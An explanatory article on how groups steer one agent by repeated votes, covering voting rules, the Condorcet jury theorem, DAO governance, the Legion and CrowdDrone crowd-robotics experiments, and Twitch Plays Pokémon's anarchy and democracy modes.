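# Steering one AI agent by continuous collective voting

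## What it means to steer an agent by repeated votes

In continuous collective voting, many people share control of a single agent by voting on what it does next. The agent carries out the winning option, and then they vote again. The agent can be a robot, a video-game character, a computer program, or an organization that acts through software. Its principals are the people or organizations that it acts for and that have a say in what it does.

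A delivery robot, for example, might reach a junction in a hospital corridor while forty principals watch through its camera. They have ten seconds to vote on whether it should go left, go right or wait. Nineteen choose left, fifteen choose right and six choose to wait, so the robot turns left. When it reaches a closed door, they vote again on whether it should push the door, wait or turn back. The group decides each move as it comes up, without ever voting on a route.

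### The parts of the model

The state is everything about the present that matters for what happens next, such as where the robot stands, how much charge it has left, and whether the door is shut. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A step vote decides only the agent's next action. An aggregation rule turns many people's inputs into one action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* defines such a rule as a function F that takes the votes v₁, …, vₙ of n people and returns a decision. For the robot, the decision is an action, which changes the state, and the principals then vote again in the new state.

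The voting rule can matter as much as the voters' opinions. The robot turned left under a plurality vote, in which the option with the most votes wins, even with less than half the votes. Under an approval vote, each person marks every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. If the fifteen people who chose right would also have accepted waiting, and everyone else marked only their favorite, waiting would have beaten left by 21 marks to 19, and the robot would have stood still.

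A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet. A person steering the agent alone usually has something like a policy in mind, but a group that votes on each step might not. The group's policy then exists only in its past decisions, and it may change whenever different people vote.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, deals mainly with one-time decisions by a fixed community, as Talmon (2023) points out in *Social Choice Around Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. Talmon sketches an alternative without separate rounds, in which each member names an ideal point between 0 and 1 at every moment and a voting rule turns these points into a continuous path. For a vehicle, each point could represent an angle of the steering wheel.

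Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study decisions made in rounds. In each round, voters mark the alternatives they approve and a voting rule picks one. A voter's utility is the number of rounds whose outcome that voter approved. They call a rule online if each decision depends only on what has happened so far, not on later votes or the number of rounds remaining. An agent that has to act immediately needs an online rule. Their model treats the decisions as independent, although they concede that in many applications the issues are not fully separable. A moving agent's decisions are not separable, since turning left determines which doors it will meet.

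### What differs from system to system

The time allowed for each vote varies widely. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, where viewers of a live stream jointly played one video-game character, a decision took seconds, while voters for Botto, an AI artist, have a week. Short votes keep the agent moving but leave voters little time to think. Some systems set no closing time. Under conviction voting, which Talmon describes, members lock up funds for or against a proposal, and their preference counts for more the longer the funds stay locked. The decision is made when support crosses a threshold.

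Systems also differ in who may vote and whether all voters have equal weight. An open crowd admits anyone watching, while a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is governed by its members. Its money and rules are held in software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party keeps, and members vote to change them. Votes usually come from governance tokens, tradable digital assets that carry one vote each, so a member with a thousand tokens has a thousand votes. The steered agent is the organization itself, and its actions are payments and changes to its own code. According to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026), votes recorded on the blockchain can trigger execution directly, but most DAOs now vote on cheaper outside platforms and typically rely on trusted members to carry out the result.

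Two further choices are easy to overlook: whether voters can talk to each other, or at least see the running tally before they vote, and whether the agent can undo its actions. A robot can usually back out of a corridor, but a DAO that has paid out its funds may never recover them.

### Two purposes of voting

Suppose all forty principals want the parcel to arrive as fast as possible and disagree only about which corridor is shorter. Their votes are then estimates of a fact, and the purpose of voting is to pool what they know. Now suppose half of them want the parcel delivered to one ward and half to another. The vote then has to produce some compromise between their goals, because no fact about corridors will settle the disagreement.

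Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, make this distinction between votes as noisy estimates of a correct answer and votes as expressions of preferences, for which there is no correct answer. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, find the same division in political philosophy between those who want outcomes to be right and those who want them to be fair. A steering system meant to pool information should therefore be judged by how often the group picks the better action, while one meant to settle differences should be judged by how often each principal gets their way and whether the procedure gave everyone a proper hearing.

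Treating votes as estimates of a correct answer also affects the choice of voting rule. Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common rules can be interpreted as giving the best statistical estimate of that answer when votes are independent and have the same pattern of error. Plurality voting can, but several other rules cannot. If two batches of votes each produce the same winner, a best estimate from all the votes should produce that winner too, and under these other rules the combined votes sometimes produce a different one.

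### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published the main result about voting as a way to pool information in 1785. If voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability, above one half, then a majority of the group is more likely to be right than any one member. The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

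*Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (Siscoe, 2022) works through the smallest case, three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that two particular voters are right and the third is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%, and there are three ways to choose the pair. The chance that all three are right is 21.6%, so a majority is right 64.8% of the time. For an odd number n of voters, each right with probability p, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k larger than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

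Step votes often offer more than two options. List and Goodin proved that the theorem extends to plurality votes over any number of options, and there the individual voter can be wrong more often than right. It is enough that each voter is likelier to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Their calculations give the chance that the correct option wins outright:

| Chance that a voter picks each option (correct one first) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
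|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 49% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 60%, 40% | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% | nearly 100% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% | 96.5% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% | nearly 100% |

The gain from majority voting depends heavily on how accurate each voter is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a group whose members are each right 60% of the time needs 17 members for its majority to be right more than 80% of the time. It needs 71 members if each is right 55% of the time, and 1,771 at 51%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

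An agent under continuous control faces these odds at every step. A crowd of 101 that is right in 97.9% of its votes will still make about two mistakes in every hundred. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting through a hundred votes without one is only about 12%. On a long task, much therefore depends on whether the group can notice a mistake and reverse it.

The theorem rests on two assumptions that steering systems have trouble meeting, and independence is the more easily broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each test the same patient for a virus. Some peculiarity of the patient's body may spoil every test, in which case adding doctors does not help. Principals who all watch one camera are in a similar position. If a glass door looks like an open passage on the screen, it looks that way to all of them, and adding voters only adds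 judgments based on the same misleading image.

Errors can also spread when voters see each other's votes. Balietti and colleagues studied 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, a voting platform for DAOs that by default shows individual votes and the running tally while voting is open. Options that the proposal's author voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. The author's own tokens accounted for only about a third of that advantage. This does not prove that other voters were copying, since authors may propose what they expect to pass, but it is hard to reconcile with each voter deciding independently.

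Principals may still benefit from discussing a vote beforehand. Discussion gives voters common sources, which makes their errors more alike, but it also spreads information and can make each voter more accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it usually improves judgment, though it can also lead to cascades of opinion or let bad opinion leaders sway voters. Voters have little time for discussion when a vote lasts ten seconds.

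The other assumption is that voters share a goal. When they want different things, there is no correct option for the majority to find, and adding voters only shows more exactly which side is larger. Repeated voting makes matters worse for the smaller side. Chandak and colleagues note that if the same 51% of voters agree in every round, choosing the most popular option each time gives them 100% of the decisions. The other 49% then have no control over the agent, even though they lose each vote by only two points.

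### Why vote continuously, and what goes wrong

One argument for continuous voting is that it leaves the agent without a single owner. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a few people now make most of the consequential choices in AI development. They argue for collective input at many points, from deciding whether to build a system to shaping its behavior while it runs. Step votes apply collective input to the running system almost as fully as possible.

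A stronger argument for voting on each step in particular is that the group can correct mistakes quickly. If it sees the robot heading the wrong way, it can say so in the next vote. Anderson (2006), in *The epistemology of democracy*, prefers John Dewey's account of democracy as a continuing experiment to Condorcet's theorem, partly because Dewey's account has room for discussion and for feedback such as periodic elections and protests. Quick correction helps only if the group can see the mistake in time and the agent can undo the action.

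The remaining argument for repeated votes is consent. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats the consent of the governed as an ongoing process that includes the power to withdraw it, and finds that research on "democratic" AI deals almost exclusively with the development phase. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that AI models' abilities and society's norms both change, so developers may need to gather people's preferences periodically. Both arguments support asking people again, but neither requires a vote on every action, and a yearly ballot might satisfy them.

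The usual alternative is to ask the public once and then train a model on the answers. The AI company Anthropic did this in its 2023 experiment Collective Constitutional AI, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents as a step toward more participatory alignment. With this method, the public has no further say unless someone asks again. Step voting lets people respond to situations that nobody foresaw, provided they are there to vote when they arise.

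Three problems recur wherever people have tried to steer an agent by repeated votes. The agent's plans may be incoherent, because a series of majority decisions that each make sense at the time can produce a course of action that hardly anyone wanted. Organized minorities can capture the agent, because a bloc of voters who agree beforehand to vote the same way can beat a larger number of people who split their votes or don't vote. Turnout, the share of available votes that people use, tends to be low, because each additional vote takes time and attention that most principals would rather give to other things.

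Low turnout also makes capture easier, since a bloc has to outvote only those who show up. Many DAO members lend their votes to a delegate, a person or program that votes on their behalf. This demands less of members' attention but concentrates power among a few delegates. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) found that in the 52 DAOs for which it had figures on delegates, the largest delegate held a median of about 42% of all delegated voting power. The paper cautions that such concentration is not in itself evidence of capture.

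## Crowds driving a robot: the Legion and CrowdDrone experiments

The roboticist and artist Ken Goldberg made an early robot that an online crowd could steer together, an industrial arm that pushed the pointer around a Ouija board. Goldberg, Chen and colleagues presented the approach at a robotics conference in *Collaborative Teleoperation via the Internet* (2000). Each user shared the arm with up to twenty others, according to the Archive of Digital Art's *Ouija 2000*. In the system described in the patent *Remote collaborative control and direction*, each user's computer sent an arrow every three seconds showing which way and how hard that user wanted to push, and a server added up the arrows to get the arm's next movement.

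Adding arrows gives the same direction as averaging them, and it works as long as users want roughly the same thing. But when a robot is heading for a pillar, half its users might steer forward and left while the other half steer forward and right. The two pushes are then (−1, 1) and (1, 1), where the first number is sideways movement and the second is forward movement. Their average is (0, 1), or straight ahead, so the robot hits the pillar that every user was trying to avoid.

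The Tele-Actor, a joint project of Berkeley and MIT, instead let users steer a person wearing a camera by voting. *The Tele-Actor System* (Song, 2009) describes work presented at a robotics conference in 2002. *Remote collaborative control and direction* describes a version in which users see a still picture from the camera with a question such as "Where should we go next?" and have about a minute to click on a spot. The server groups neighboring clicks into clusters, and the actor follows the largest one. If users click to the left and right of a pillar, the clicks form two clusters, and the actor goes to the side with more clicks rather than into the pillar.

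Some votes took more than a minute, which is a long time for a moving machine. Tang (2002), in *The Tele-Reporter*, recalls that the MIT version of the Tele-Actor had five-minute rounds, which ended early only if more than half the users backed one suggestion. More often than not, users split among several suggestions and waited the full five minutes.

### Legion's five rules

In 2011, Lasecki, Murray and colleagues cut the voting period to one second in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*. Their system, Legion, lets a crowd operate almost any computer program. The owner marks off part of the screen, describes the task in ordinary words and names a price. Legion streams video of that area to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. It merges their key presses and mouse clicks into one stream of commands, so the program responds as if one person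 were using it. A crowd can drive a robot this way by operating the robot's control page.

Lasecki and colleagues compared five aggregation rules. Under "solo", a single worker controls the program throughout. Under "mob", every input from every worker goes straight to the program. Under "vote", Legion gathers inputs for one second, takes each worker's latest input as a weighted vote, and sends only the winner. Under "active", a randomly chosen worker has control until they send nothing for five seconds, and then another random worker takes over. Under "leader", the worker who has agreed most with the crowd takes control at the start of each second, and their inputs take effect immediately.

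After each one-second window, the vote rule updates every worker's weight:

wᵢ(t+1) = α · wᵢ(t) + (1 − α) · S/N

Here wᵢ(t) is worker i's weight in window t, S is the combined weight of everyone who voted for the same action as worker i, and N is the number of voters. The constant α < 1 sets how slowly the influence of past behavior fades.

Suppose five workers start with equal weights, α is 0.9, and in every window four of them press "up" while the fifth presses "left". Each of the four keeps 0.9 + 0.1 × 4/5, or 98%, of their weight per window. The fifth keeps 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/5, or 92%. After ten seconds, the fifth worker has about 53% as much weight as each of the others. The formula doesn't depend on whether "up" was the right key. It reduces the influence of careless workers if the majority is usually right, but it also reduces the influence of a worker who has seen something the others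 missed.

The leader rule uses the same formula but replaces S/N with a different measure of agreement. Legion lists the share of a worker's inputs that went to each action, makes the same list for the whole crowd, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖). The result is 1 if the worker's mix of actions matches the crowd's and 0 if they have no action in common.

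### The robot and the spreadsheet

In the main experiment, workers had to drive a Rovio, a cheap webcam on wheels, into a tea kettle a few feet away. They could see the kettle from the start, but objects blocked the direct path, and the robot drifted left when told to go straight. Lasecki and colleagues ran ten trials per rule and stopped any that lasted more than ten minutes. In a second experiment, which covered only three of the rules, workers copied a table from a photograph of a whiteboard into an online spreadsheet.

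| Rule | Robot runs completed | Mean time for the robot task (standard deviation) | Spreadsheets completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 of 10 | 101.7 s (81.0) | 9 of 10 |
| Active | 10 of 10 | 165.7 s (166.3) | 9 of 10 |
| Mob | 8 of 10 | 205.8 s (140.1) | – |
| Vote | 8 of 10 | 232.4 s (110.5) | 0 of 10 |
| Solo | 4 of 10 | 56.0 s (12.9), completed runs only | – |

Three local students who each drove the robot alone averaged 46.3 seconds, less than half the time of the best crowd rule. A single remote worker was nearly as fast as the students when the run succeeded, but just four of ten solo runs did, because workers who did not finish quickly disconnected. The active rule, which differs from solo mainly in replacing a worker who stops, succeeded in all ten runs, so much of the crowd's contribution was to supply replacements. Choosing the replacement by agreement instead of at random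 also helped, since the leader rule was significantly faster than active on the robot task.

The robot trial is weaker evidence against voting than the success rates make it look. Both failures in the twenty vote and leader runs came under the vote rule, but if two failures were distributed at random among those runs, both would be vote runs about 24% of the time. The spreadsheet result, none out of ten against nine out of ten, is much harder to explain by chance.

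Lasecki and colleagues' explanation is that close votes string together actions from different plans. At an obstacle, some workers want to go left and others right. When support is nearly even, one worker pausing or joining can change the winner, so the robot turns left one second and right the next. Even if each worker votes consistently, the robot follows nobody's plan and may hit the obstacle.

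The spreadsheet task fits this explanation well. Workers could fill in the cells in several sensible orders, using letters, digits, arrow keys and mouse clicks, so they seldom had reason to press the same key in the same second. The robot task fits less well because the experimenters designed it to have only one general path. Delay may have mattered more there. In a separate test, workers took an average of 0.85 seconds to press a key that appeared on their screens, with a standard deviation of 0.74 seconds, so their reactions to a single event could easily fall into different one-second windows. But mob, which has no window, was not significantly faster than vote, so delay cannot be the full explanation either.

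### What a temporary leader gives up

A vote can stop one worker's mistake before it reaches the robot, but a leader's mistake takes effect at once. The other workers can respond only by disagreeing, which may lead to a new leader at the next election. Lasecki and colleagues concede that putting one worker in control trades trust for speed. They suggest that users may have to accept slower control to get more reliability where errors have serious consequences.

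The leader rule also keeps a steady minority from leading. If three of five workers always press "up" and two always press "left", the crowd's mix is 60% up and 40% left. The cosine measure gives each worker in the majority 0.83 and each in the minority 0.55, so once past scores have faded, the leader always comes from the majority. This does little harm when everyone wants to reach the same kettle, but it would matter a great deal if the two wanted to go somewhere else.

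A worker's agreement with the crowd affected their pay as well as their influence. Each worker earned 5 cents if the crowd completed the task, and up to 10 cents more depending on the time taken and that agreement. In early experiments the screen showed which action the crowd had chosen. Workers quickly learned to copy it to raise their scores, and the quality of their input fell. Copied votes also lack the independence that the Condorcet jury theorem requires. The designers then hid the chosen action and told workers only whether the robot had last followed them or the crowd.

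Donath, Spiegel and colleagues had built a similar incentive into an interface for the Tele-Actor project, described in *Collaborative Tele-directing*. Users spent points to vote and received a bonus for backing the winning goal. The designers wanted the group to converge quickly, but such a bonus rewards users for guessing which goal others will choose, whether or not that goal is a good one.

Copying can usefully preserve a plan after the people who made it have left. In *Crowd Memory*, Lasecki, White and colleagues (2012) had a Legion crowd steer a character through a ring of rooms in the video game *Half-Life 2* for an hour. Each room had two buttons, either of which opened the next door, and only the first workers were told which to press. The entire crowd turned over several times, yet it pressed the same button as before more than 95% of the time. Newcomers seemed to wait until they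 had seen what the others did. However, the researchers counted a press as correct if it repeated the previous one, so the crowd could have repeated a bad choice just as consistently. Near the end, the number of connected workers briefly fell to zero, and the next group picked the other button.

### Voting on a simulated drone

Salisbury, Stein and Ramchurn (2015), in *Real-time Opinion Aggregation Methods for Crowd Robotics*, tested the leader rule against voting and got nearly the opposite result. Their platform, CrowdDrone, let Mechanical Turk workers fly a simulated four-rotor drone with the arrow keys. The team ran ten experiments with each of four rules on each of two courses. 480 people took part, with 4 to 13 active in any one experiment and an average of 4.4 voting in each two-second period.

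Two of the rules, mob and leader, came from Legion, although leaders now held control for two seconds at a time. The other two were new. Real-time majority counted the weighted votes from the past two seconds whenever a new vote arrived, so the drone did not have to wait for a voting window to close. As in Legion, workers gained weight by agreeing with the crowd.

Real-time Borda adapts the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns points for its place in each ranking. Voters can't write out rankings while flying, so the software infers one from each key press. It keeps separate counts for movement and turning. Pressing "forward" gives 3 points to moving forward, 2 to staying put and 1 to moving back. In the turning count, it gives 2 points to not turning and 1 each to turning left and right. Pressing "left" gives 3 points to turning left, 2 to not turning and 1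 to turning right. In the movement count, it gives 2 points to staying put and 1 each to moving forward and back. The drone carries out the winners of both counts at once, so it can turn while moving forward.

If f of n votes are for "forward", moving forward gets n + 2f points and staying put gets 2n, so forward wins outright only with more than half the votes. A left turn also needs more than half of the same votes, so the drone can do both only if the votes split evenly between them and the software breaks both ties in favor of motion. Even splits can easily happen among four voters, but in a large crowd the drone would mostly move only when one key has a majority.

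On the first course, a figure of eight marked by thirteen rings, Borda was the fastest rule. It was 1.8 seconds per ring faster than leader and strayed about as far from the ideal path, 39 centimeters on average. Real-time majority stayed 10 centimeters closer to that path than leader, and mob stayed 15 centimeters closer. Under leader, the drone received no command for 12.5 seconds of every minute, significantly longer than under any other rule, because it had to wait for one person to press a key.

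The second course was a corridor in which a wall with a single gap appeared in front of the drone at five points. The researchers measured how long the drone took to change its heading by 20 degrees. It took 1.2 seconds under Borda and 1.6 seconds under mob, while slow leaders delayed it under the leader rule. In one run, the worker in charge did nothing when a wall appeared, and the drone turned only after the other workers' disagreement had passed control to someone else. Salisbury (2018) points out in *Crowd Robotics* that the leader rule can never perform better than an individual, because it uses the crowd only to choose a person.

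CrowdDrone therefore does not confirm Legion's finding that a temporary leader works best, but the two experiments differed in their tasks and pay. The rings marked out the drone's route and each wall had only one gap, so workers rarely had two good plans to choose between. Salisbury and colleagues expected voting to work poorly where two paths looked equally good, but neither course tested that. They also did not try Legion's vote rule with its fixed window. Their workers had less reason to hurry because they were paid for voting at all, while Legion's workers earned more for agreement and speed.

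Together, the results favor voting when the route is obvious and quick reactions matter, and a single leader when several plans could work. Lasecki and colleagues had already suggested combining the two, with the mob in control most of the time and a leader taking over where the crowd might disagree, but neither team tested this.

*Crowdsourcing Controller* (Lesniak and Maistro, 2022) addressed the timing problem with a game in which a crowd makes a dinosaur jump over or duck under obstacles. The software waits until enough players have pressed a key, allows a moment for late votes, and then counts them, rather than using a fixed voting window. Players' votes gain weight when they side with the majority. If players keep opposing it, their weight can fall below zero, and their votes then count against the options they choose. Both features kept the dinosaur running longer in tests with simulated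 players and with nine real ones. Negative weights defend against sabotage, but they also penalize players who are right when most are wrong.

### Small crowds with one goal

These crowds were very small. Up to 14 people voted during a Legion robot run, but on average only 3.1 voted in any one-second window. With so few voters, one person pausing can turn a two-to-one decision into a tie, and a majority vote among three people is not much more accurate than one person's choice. The trials therefore don't show how well voting would work with a hundred people watching the robot, when one person's absence would matter less.

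Keeping even these few workers involved was difficult. Several people emailed Lasecki and colleagues to say that the robot was not following their instructions, and the researchers suspected that workers who felt ignored quit sooner. In CrowdDrone, workers pressed significantly fewer keys under the leader rule, possibly because most of them could see no effect. Giving one person control may make the robot faster but also drive away the workers needed to replace that person.

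The workers were also paid strangers with a common task and no stake in where the robot went, so the trials measured how well a crowd pools its judgments, not how fairly it settles a conflict. Salisbury and colleagues rejected the mob rule, despite its good results, because one malicious worker could take over the drone by pressing keys rapidly. But they detected no malicious workers in the trials, so it remained unknown how well the voting rules would resist an organized bloc.

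The Tele-Actor demonstration at MIT in spring 2001 shows how a crowd may behave without a common task. Guests at a sponsors' lunch steered the actor from kiosks. Tang recalls that they first told the actor to talk to a particular person, and within minutes were telling the actor to stand on a chair and bark like a dog. Tang blamed the lack of an overall goal and a system of equal votes that did not stop a few disruptive users from swaying the group. In Tang's successor system, the person taking directions played a reporter and could veto the winning suggestion. A veto took five reputation points from the user who had proposed it, usually enough to remove all of that user's votes, and the user regained one point per round.

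## Twitch Plays Pokémon: a crowd playing one character

In February 2014, more than a million people shared control of a single video-game character on Twitch Plays Pokémon, a channel on the live video site Twitch. Legion's robot, by comparison, never had more than 14 voters in a run. An anonymous programmer had connected the 1996 game *Pokémon Red* to the channel's chat, where anyone could press a button in the game by typing one of seven commands. "Up", "down", "left" and "right" moved the character, "a" accepted, "b" canceled, and "start" opened the menu.

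In *Pokémon Red*, the player catches and trains creatures, wins eight medals in battles against computer-controlled trainers, and then faces a final series of battles. The two sides in a battle take turns, so quick reactions don't matter. *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (Aleta and Moreno, 2019) gives 26 hours as the average time for one person to finish. Twitch's *TPP Victory! The Thundershock Heard Around the World* (2014) reports that 1,165,140 people sent commands and that the crowd finished after 16 days, 7 hours and 45 minutes of nonstop play, which is about 15 times the average for one person.

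So many people played that they overloaded the system, and the video reached them 20 to 30 seconds late. They had to choose each command without seeing where the character currently was.

### Control by lottery

For the first five days, the software held no votes and passed commands to the game one after another, much like Legion's "mob" rule. Each action took a little under a second, and any command that arrived in the meantime had no effect. *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* (Haque, 2019) adds that the software skipped many commands to shorten its queue. In effect, it picked each action at random, with odds that depended on how often people were sending that command. If 70% of the incoming commands were "right", the character had about a 70% chance of going right next.

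In a lottery like this, a bloc that sends 10% of the commands gets about 10% of the moves, whereas a plurality vote might give it none. But the lottery makes long sequences unreliable. Even if 90% of commands are correct at every step, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Saboteurs who send 10% of the commands would complete a given three-move sequence only once in a thousand tries. The lottery therefore protected well against sabotage that needed several moves in a row, but not against sabotage that took a single button press.

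The players made their plans outside the game. The games site Kotaku described a shared online document that always showed the current goal and linked to maps and instructions. Because the game was old, anyone could look up what came next. Sidney Carr, who ran the document, thought the crowd progressed mainly because most players were trying to win.

A shared plan could still fail at a single step. To cross water, the players needed a Pokémon that could learn to surf. One camp wanted to buy a water stone to turn a creature called Eevee into a water Pokémon, while the other wanted to take one that the game gives away. The crowd accidentally bought a fire stone, turned Eevee into a fire Pokémon, and released two other members of its team in the process.

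### The ledge

On the third day, the character reached an area where one button press was enough for sabotage. Part of the route runs beside a ledge, which the character can jump down but not climb. Along this stretch players only need to press "right", but a single "down" drops the character off the path and forces it to walk around and start again. A single player can cross the area in less than two minutes, but the crowd took 15 hours.

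Aleta and Moreno could see the failed attempts in the chat log. The share of "right" commands rose as the character walked along the ledge. After a fall, that share dropped and the share of "left" commands rose as the crowd steered the character back. The character finally got past the hardest stretch but lost a battle on the other side, and the game sent it back outside the area to begin again.

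Saboteurs alone can hardly explain the 15 hours. If the stretch beside the ledge were twenty tiles long and one command in ten were "down", the character would get across about 12% of the time. The crowd would then need eight or nine attempts on average, each lasting a few minutes at most.

### How delay traps a crowd

Aleta and Moreno therefore built a model that included the delay. An earlier version of their study, *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2018), describes the map as a network of 467 tiles. The character can face four ways on each tile, which gives 1,868 states. Moving in the direction it already faces takes one command, and moving in any other direction takes two, because it must turn first.

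In an ordinary Markov chain, the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. In this model, the crowd's commands depend on the state n steps earlier, where n steps take 25 seconds. If everyone sends the best command for what they see, the command at step t is

a(t) = π(s(t − n))

where s(t − n) is the state on the delayed screen and π is the policy that gives the best move from each state. That policy would take a character straight to the exit if there were no delay. With the delay, the simulated character went around in a loop and never got out.

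To see why, suppose the character is on a simpler map, walking right along a wall at one tile per second, and has to turn up through a gap. The players see the game 25 seconds late, so when the screen shows the character at the gap, it is already 25 tiles past it. The crowd sends "up", and the character bumps into the wall. Once the screen shows the character past the gap, the crowd sends "left" until it sees the character at the gap again, but by then the character is 25 tiles past it on the other side. The character walks back and forth forever, although each player is choosing the best command for the picture in front of them.

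Real players never all send the same command, so Aleta and Moreno filled the model with 100 simulated users of three kinds. The "herd" sends the best command for the delayed picture, "noisy" users send random commands, and saboteurs always send "down". With no saboteurs and 1% noisy users, the character needed almost 3,000 hours on average to leave the area. The time fell quickly as the share of noisy users grew and was shortest at about 40%. The results were similar with a delay of 20 or 30 seconds.

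Random commands help because they break the loop. On the simpler map, one stray "up" as the character passes the gap gets it through. With very little noise, the character repeats the same mistake for a long time before that happens. With too much, it wanders and seldom gets near the exit. At 40% noise, most commands still push it the right way, but its path varies enough to get it out of the loops. Saboteurs usually slowed the character, but when there was little noise they could speed it up, since a malicious "down" also breaks a loop.

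These results depend on the lottery. If the simulated users had held a plurality vote at each step, the 60 members of the herd would always have outvoted the 40 noisy users, and the character would have returned to its loop. Voting filters out a minority's errors, which is its main benefit under the Condorcet jury theorem, but this filtering does harm when the majority is reacting to an old picture.

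To estimate how many saboteurs there were, Aleta and Moreno looked at the most active players, those who had sent more than 25 commands in the area. The share of "down" commands was unusually high for 7% of these players, by a standard test for outliers, and more than half for 1%. Either figure is consistent with the 15 hours in the model. Haque used software to detect unusual behavior over a much longer period, such as repeatedly sending the least popular command, and estimated that about 1% of users were saboteurs. Haque could test the software only on a few accounts that Haque controlled, because nobody knew who the real saboteurs were.

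Aleta and Moreno conclude that people who deviated from the crowd made it possible to get past the ledge, whether they were careless, hostile or clever. The model supports this for a herd that never allows for the delay, but Aleta and Moreno acknowledge that some real players learned to allow for it. A player who sends "up" 25 seconds early, so that it arrives in time, also deviates from the crowd, but not at random. The surviving log for this part of the game records commands only to the nearest minute, which is too coarse to distinguish luck from skill in the useful deviations.

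Kotaku described two ways players worked around the delay. One was to open the start menu shortly before a turn. Late commands then moved the menu cursor instead of the character, and players could begin sending the new direction before they closed the menu. The other was for cutting down a tree, which required the character to stand directly in front of it. Players first took the character into a building whose door was in line with the tree. When the character came out, they only had to keep sending "down", so exact timing no longer mattered.

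Delay also limits how many people can usefully act at once, according to a simple model in *A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon* (Chen, 2014). In the model, players take ten seconds on average to choose a move and are right 99% of the time, but a correct move becomes a mistake if someone else sends another command before the first one shows on the screen. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, 19 players finish about seven times faster than one player, because the group can move as soon as its quickest member has decided. With more than 46 players, duplicate commands undo so much progress that the group is no longer certain to finish.

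By the same formula, even two players are too many when the delay is 25 seconds. Since the real crowd finished the game with thousands of players, Chen's assumption about duplicate commands must be far too pessimistic for most of the game. A second "right" does no harm in a long corridor, though it can at a turn.

### The first vote and the start9 protest

On the sixth day, after the crowd had spent almost 24 hours in a maze, the programmer took the channel offline and changed the rule. The programmer explained in MCV's *When Twitch Played Pokémon* that precise movements had become impossible with so many players. When the channel returned, the software used a step vote by plurality, counting commands for ten seconds and carrying out only the most popular one. Progress was slow, and after about 15 minutes the programmer shortened the voting period to five seconds.

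Slower moves make delay less of a problem. Players who see the game 25 seconds late are 25 moves behind at one move per second, and only five behind at one move every five seconds. They still have to allow for the delay, but they overshoot by less. Haque puts the later voting period at 20 seconds, and MCV puts it at 30. If it did reach 30 seconds, voters could usually see the result of one vote before the next one closed.

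The new system also let people vote for a sequence of up to nine button presses instead of a single press. A player could type "aleftright" to accept, go left and then go right, or "start9" to press start nine times. But seven buttons allow more than 40 million sequences of nine presses, so players who agreed on where to go could easily split their votes among slightly different ones.

Opponents of the change had no such difficulty, because they all sent "start9", which repeatedly opened and closed the menu while the character stood still. Aleta and Moreno found that these messages rose from 4 a minute to over 300 a minute within about three minutes. The protest stalled the game for more than eight minutes.

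The protesters didn't need a majority. Kirwan (2024), in *An investigation into how distributed creative communities engage in the creative process*, counted the commands in the chat logs day by day. On the day of the protest, the most common ordinary command was "left", at an average of about 110 a minute. If traffic during the protest was near that average, 300 identical messages a minute were enough to win one vote after another, because the other players split their votes among several buttons. Over the whole day, "start9" made up less than 2% of game commands. The protesters briefly captured the vote as a bloc, aiming only to restore the old rule.

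### Voting on the voting rule

The programmer gave in and brought back the lottery, but about two hours later added a second, continuous vote on which mode to use. Players could type "democracy" for step votes or "anarchy" for the lottery, and a meter on the screen showed the balance. The game switched to democracy when more than 75% of those voting on the mode chose it, and back to anarchy when that share fell below 25%. Players never got to vote on these thresholds, which the programmer later changed to 80% and 50%.

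Nearly 400,000 people took part in this second vote over the rest of the game. Aleta and Moreno found that 54% of them voted only for democracy, 28% only for anarchy, and 18% for both. Yet the crowd played most of the game under anarchy.

Democracy mode seldom started, largely because it needed a 75% supermajority. Among people who always voted the same way, democrats had about 66% support. Even if everyone who voted both ways had sided with them, they would have had only 72%. These figures describe the whole period, and the balance could be quite different at any one moment. The total number of votes rose before each switch to democracy mode, so the democrats passed the threshold by mobilizing at the right time.

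Democracy mode ended quickly because most democrats, once they had won, stopped voting on the mode and started playing. Anarchists were clearly the smaller group, and under the original rule they needed 75% of the votes to bring back anarchy. Suppose 660 democrats and 340 anarchists were present, and all the anarchists kept voting. Democracy mode would last as long as 114 democrats also kept voting, so it would end only if more than four-fifths of the democrats stopped. This is roughly what happened again and again. Under the later rule, 340 democrats would have had to keep voting, so anarchy could return after only about half of the 660 democrats stopped.

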